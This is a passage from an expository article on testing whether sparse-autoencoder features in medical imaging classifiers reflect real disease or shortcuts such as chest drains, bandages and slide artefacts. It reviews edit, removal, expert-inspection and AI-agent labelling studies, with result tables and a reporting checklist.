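Patients with and without a drain also differ in other ways, some of them unrecorded. Editing an image avoids this problem by changing one thing in one patient's image. DeGrave and colleagues did this when they swapped the left and right markers between X-rays. If someone erases a drain and B falls from 2 to 0, B responds to whatever the edit changed.

If erasing a chest drain from an image changes the classifier's output, the drain may not be the only reason, because the edit can also leave a smooth smear or remove the lung edge underneath. Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues, in *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, list the risk of new artefacts as a drawback of methods that edit medical images. A partial safeguard is to make an edit of the same size and kind elsewhere in the image and compare how the output changes in each case.

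Erasing a drain from an image can show that a feature is spurious, but not that it is real. To support the claim that D is real, a researcher would have to add a sign of the disease, for instance by painting a dark band of air beside a healthy lung. If D rises, it responds to the painted band. But the band is based on what the researcher thinks a pneumothorax looks like, so the result applies to patients only as far as the researcher is right.

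A program can also search for the edit. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes counterfactual explanations, in which a program changes an image as little as possible until the classifier's output changes. A person then looks at what the program changed. The paper's example is a smile classifier trained on photographs in which smiles usually came with a bolder watermark. One edit turned a straight mouth into a smile, but another made the watermark bolder and left the mouth unchanged, which suggests that the classifier was using the watermark as a shortcut.

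The search may find only a faint, noise-like pattern, which is often enough to change a classifier's answer but doesn't show which features the classifier uses. The program therefore uses an image generator to keep its edits realistic. Delzer and Bender trained their generator on the same biased images as the classifier, so it may have learned to produce the disease and the shortcut together. If so, editing one could bring in some of the other.

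### Removing a latent

A researcher can test whether the classifier relies on a latent by setting it to zero for every image and rerunning the classifier. If the predictions change, the classifier was using the latent. Removing either B or D would change the predictions, so the test does not distinguish a spurious feature from a real one. Unchanged predictions do not rule out reliance on the feature either, since another latent may carry the same information.

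Removal is more informative when researchers know which test images contain the shortcut. Ahsan and colleagues used photographs of skin lesions in which half of the benign lesions, but only 0.5% of the malignant ones, appear with a coloured bandage. A classifier trained on these photographs can treat a bandage as a sign that a lesion is harmless, so it could miss a melanoma photographed with one.

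Researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations just before the classifier's output. On a small set of annotated images, they computed the correlation between each latent's activation and the presence of a bandage. They then set the 1% of latents with the highest correlations to zero, rebuilt the activations from the rest and passed them to the original classifier without retraining it.

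The annotated images could all be benign, which would save labour and extend stratification to the choice of latents. When every image has the same diagnosis, a latent cannot correlate with bandages merely because it tracks malignancy.

The table gives accuracy on malignant lesions with bandages, the group where the classifiers did worst. It compares removal with deep feature reweighting, which retrains the last layer on equal numbers of images from all four combinations of diagnosis and bandage. Removal used only the two benign groups, so with 25 images per group it needed 50 annotations, while reweighting needed 100.

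| Annotated images per group | ResNet50, removal | ResNet50, reweighting | AlexNet, removal | AlexNet, reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original classifier) | 33.5% | 33.5% | 38.6% | 38.6% |
| 25 | 74.3% | 20.6% | 51.6% | 47.0% |
| 50 | 74.2% | 30.3% | 53.5% | 52.2% |
| 100 | 74.3% | 58.4% | 55.1% | 58.4% |
| 200 | 74.6% | 73.0% | 57.1% | 66.1% |

For ResNet50, 50 annotated images were enough, and adding more hardly helped. With only 100 test images in this group, the sampling error is about 9 percentage points either way, far less than the 41-point gain. The gain for AlexNet was much smaller, and reweighting did better with 100 or more images per group. Ahsan and colleagues link the steady ResNet50 results to latents that clearly encode the bandage, so the method seems to depend on how well the autoencoder isolates the shortcut.

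They do not report removing the same number of latents at random, which would show how much the choice of latents mattered. The bandage annotations identified the latents as spurious, while removing the latents showed that the classifier relied on them and that doing so caused errors.

### Asking a pathologist

If nobody suspects a particular shortcut, an expert can look at the images that activate a feature most strongly. *Prototype-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Whole Slide Image Classification* (Sun, van Midden and colleagues, 2025) introduces ProtoMIL, a method that builds this inspection into the training of a tumour classifier. An existing pathology network turns each patch of a slide into 512 numbers, and a sparse autoencoder turns those into 2,048 latents. Only 74 latents were ever active across 7.7 million patches from two datasets, Camelyon16 (lymph nodes from breast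 cancer patients) and PANDA (prostate tissue).

Seventy-four latents are few enough to check by hand. For each one, the researchers took the ten patches with the highest activation out of 10,000 normal and 10,000 tumour patches and showed them to a pathologist. The pathologist judged that 75% of the latents found in Camelyon16 and 86% of those found in PANDA each captured a single feature of the tissue. Five latents responded to artefacts: blue ink, yellow ink, pen marks, black pigment and blur.

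The classifier adds up the latents' contributions, so the researchers could also see which ones contributed most. A latent's contribution to a slide's score is its activation in each patch, multiplied by the patch's attention score and by the latent's weight, and summed over all patches. On PANDA, three of the ten largest contributors responded to blur or to the edge of the tissue, which have no diagnostic meaning.

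Sun and colleagues set the artefact and non-diagnostic latents to zero and retrained the classifier. On Camelyon16, accuracy rose from 0.907 to 0.926 and AUC fell from 0.918 to 0.913. On PANDA, accuracy stayed at 0.916 and AUC fell from 0.970 to 0.964. The classifier therefore performed about as well without those latents. The test slides came from the same datasets as the training slides, so it is unknown whether the retrained classifier does better at a new hospital. AUC may have fallen partly because the classifier lost a shortcut that still worked on those test slides.

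An expert who sees only a latent's top ten images also misses the rest of its range. If the latent has its highest values on drains and moderate values on the edge of a collapsed lung, the expert would call it a drain detector. Showing images from the whole range, without their labels, would be a better test. Even then, the expert judges what the feature responds to, and the structure they recognize may not be why the feature predicts the disease.

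### Asking an AI agent

Checking 12,288 latents is a lot of work for a radiologist. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), Fel, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, gave part of the job to a language model. In one experiment, they trained a pneumothorax classifier on chest X-rays from Stanford's CheXpert dataset. The drain was a perfect shortcut in the training images because 576 patients had both a pneumothorax and a drain, and 576 had neither.

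The classifier was a single linear layer on top of a pretrained X-ray network, which they left unchanged. The experiment then went as follows.

1. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 12,288 latents on the network's activations and kept the 120 latents that best separated the two groups of training images.
2. For each of these, they showed Claude Opus 5.5, a language model that can read images, the five training X-rays with the strongest activation and marked the places that activated the latent.
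3. The model scored each latent from 0 (evidence of pneumothorax) to 10 (a spurious cue). They kept the 38 latents with a score of at least 8.
4. They used these latents to sort 600 other X-rays into those with strong and weak spurious cues, and took the average difference between the two sets as a direction in the activations. A richer version used several directions.
5. They trained the classifier with a penalty for relying on those directions.

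For one direction v and classifier weights w, the simplest penalty gives

loss = classification error + λ(w·v)²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The loss is lowest when the classifier fits the labels while giving no weight to v.

The instructions in step 2 described spurious cues in general terms and did not mention drains. The agent still picked out latents for drains, as well as for ECG leads, printed text and image borders. A second agent, whose instructions named the drain problem, chose 24 latents as tubes or drains. The first agent had also chosen 18 of these.

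Fel and colleagues tested the classifiers on 100 patients, 25 for each combination of pneumothorax and drain. Without the penalty, accuracy in the worst of the four groups was 33.3%. Training the same classifier on balanced groups raised it to 56.0%. Several versions with the penalty and the agents' directions reached at least 56.0%.

That result is promising for the agents but weak for the classifier. Tossing a coin would get 50% in every group. The 56% is 14 of 25 patients, with a 95% interval from about 37% to 73%, so the test is too small to show that any version beat balanced training.

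The experiment also relied on drain labels, although the agents saw none. The 600 X-rays in step 4 had equal numbers with and without drains in each disease group, and the researchers chose the settings, including the number of directions, on validation patients grouped by drain. A hospital without drain labels could do neither. The confounding was artificial too, since in practice some patients with pneumothorax have no drain and the training images would include them. Fel and colleagues do not report comparing the agents' scores with a radiologist's, and all the images came from one hospital. An agent's score is therefore best used to decide which latents an expert should look at first.

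### Do heatmaps warn of errors at a new hospital?

A saliency map is a heatmap of the parts of an image that contributed most to a prediction. Developers often display one beside the prediction, hoping a doctor will notice when the classifier has relied on the wrong part of the image. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two networks on NIH X-rays and tested them on 25,554 X-rays from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi.

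They summarised each map by its enrichment:

enrichment = (share of the heat that falls on the chest) / (share of the image that the chest covers)

A value of 1 means that the heat is no more concentrated on the chest than elsewhere. The researchers then compared how well this number and the network's confidence, meaning how far its score lies above the threshold, separate true positives from false positives. The table gives AUCs for one of the networks, DenseNet-121. The last row starts from a combination of two confidence measures fitted at the NIH.

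| | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment alone | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |
| Confidence alone | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |
| Change when enrichment joins the confidence measures | +0.002 | −0.009 | −0.023 |

Enrichment predicted errors no better than guessing at the NIH and Stanford. It was somewhat informative in Hanoi, but adding it made the warning worse there because the rule had been fitted at the NIH, where enrichment had the opposite relationship to errors. After accounting for confidence, maps concentrated on the chest accompanied slightly more errors at the NIH and fewer in Hanoi. For the second network, a vision transformer, adding enrichment changed almost nothing. Across both networks and all three sites, the confidence intervals rule out a gain above 0.011.

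Chapagai and colleagues think much of the reversal comes from the mix of findings at each hospital, and differences in label quality may contribute. They tested only one summary of the maps, and they applied it to whole predictions rather than single learned features. Even so, the result is a reason not to call a feature real just because its heatmap looks sensible. A heatmap for B would easily look sensible, because a chest drain lies inside the chest.

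### Do detection and correction work when others try them?

Delzer and Bender compared five ways of using little data to correct a classifier that has learned a known shortcut. In one test, they took tissue patches from two of the Camelyon17 hospitals, whose slides differ in tint. In the first version, 98% of the healthy patches came from one hospital and 98% of the tumour patches from the other. In the second, the healthy patches came equally from both hospitals, but 98% of the tumour patches came from one.

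Each version had 800 training patches and 200 validation patches. On the first version, the uncorrected classifier scored 99.0% in validation and 55.3% on a test set with equal numbers of patches from all four combinations of hospital and diagnosis. The table gives the average accuracy over those four groups after each correction, when the researchers knew which hospital every patch came from.

| Correction | First version | Second version |
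|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 75.4% |
| Retrain the last layer on balanced groups | 63.2% | 81.8% |
| Give more weight to groups with high error | 72.6% | 81.0% |
| Project out the hospital's direction | 72.1% | 81.5% |
| Penalise reliance on the hospital's direction | 81.3% | 75.1% |
| Add edited images that a teacher has checked | 78.7% | 75.4% |

The penalty, which resembles the one Fel and colleagues used, was the best method on the first version and the worst on the second. So a good result on one dataset is poor evidence that a correction will work on another, even when both have the same tissue, hospitals and shortcut.

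The method based on edited images did best on six of the nine dataset versions, which also included faces, coloured squares and ovarian follicles. It creates counterfactual images, and a teacher checks whether the diagnosis has really changed. Here the teacher was another network standing in for a human expert, and it was trained on balanced data that the other methods did not get. Bender also helped to develop the method, so a comparison by an independent group would be useful.

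Finding the shortcut automatically was harder than correcting it. Delzer and Bender tried grouping similar heatmaps, expecting images classified by a shortcut to end up together. They could not get usable labels for four of the nine versions, including the first Camelyon17 version. Some of the successes took a lot of tuning, and they doubt that someone who did not already know the shortcut could have repeated them.

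There was also too little data to choose between settings. The rare groups had two validation images each, so a single image changed a group's accuracy by 50 percentage points and the average over the four groups by 12.5. Some corrections did better with the flawed automatic labels than with the true ones, which Delzer and Bender attribute to this unreliable selection. A project that has only a handful of patients for whom the shortcut fails may do better to use them for testing than for tuning.

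### What a study should report

A reader who wants to judge the claim that a feature is real needs to know which rival explanations the researchers tested and how hard they tested them. That calls for at least the following:

- what the disease label records (a biopsy, a report or a reading of the image), and how often it is wrong
- the suspected shortcuts, and how often each appears with and without the disease at every hospital
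- the feature's signed strength within each group of patients who share the shortcut, with the number of patients and an interval that comes from resampling patients, not patches
- how many features the researchers examined, and which hospital's data they used for training, ranking, tuning and the final test
- every use of shortcut labels, including in choosing settings
- for edits, examples of the edited images and the response to control edits
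- for removals, the effect of removing other latents of similar strength
- for inspections, who judged the images, what they saw, whether they knew the labels and how often two judges agreed
- the features that failed, and the tests that the researchers planned but could not run

The study by Chapagai and colleagues is a useful model for part of this. They fixed three hypotheses and the main measure before the analysis, marked later analyses as exploratory, and followed a published checklist for AI in medical imaging. The results gave at most partial support to two of the hypotheses and none to the third, which readers can see because the team wrote the hypotheses down first.

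Full reporting can also show that a positive result leaves a wide range of strengths possible. At the constructed hospital, D has a strength of 0.8 among patients without a drain, but only 15 of those patients have a pneumothorax, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.25 to 1.35.
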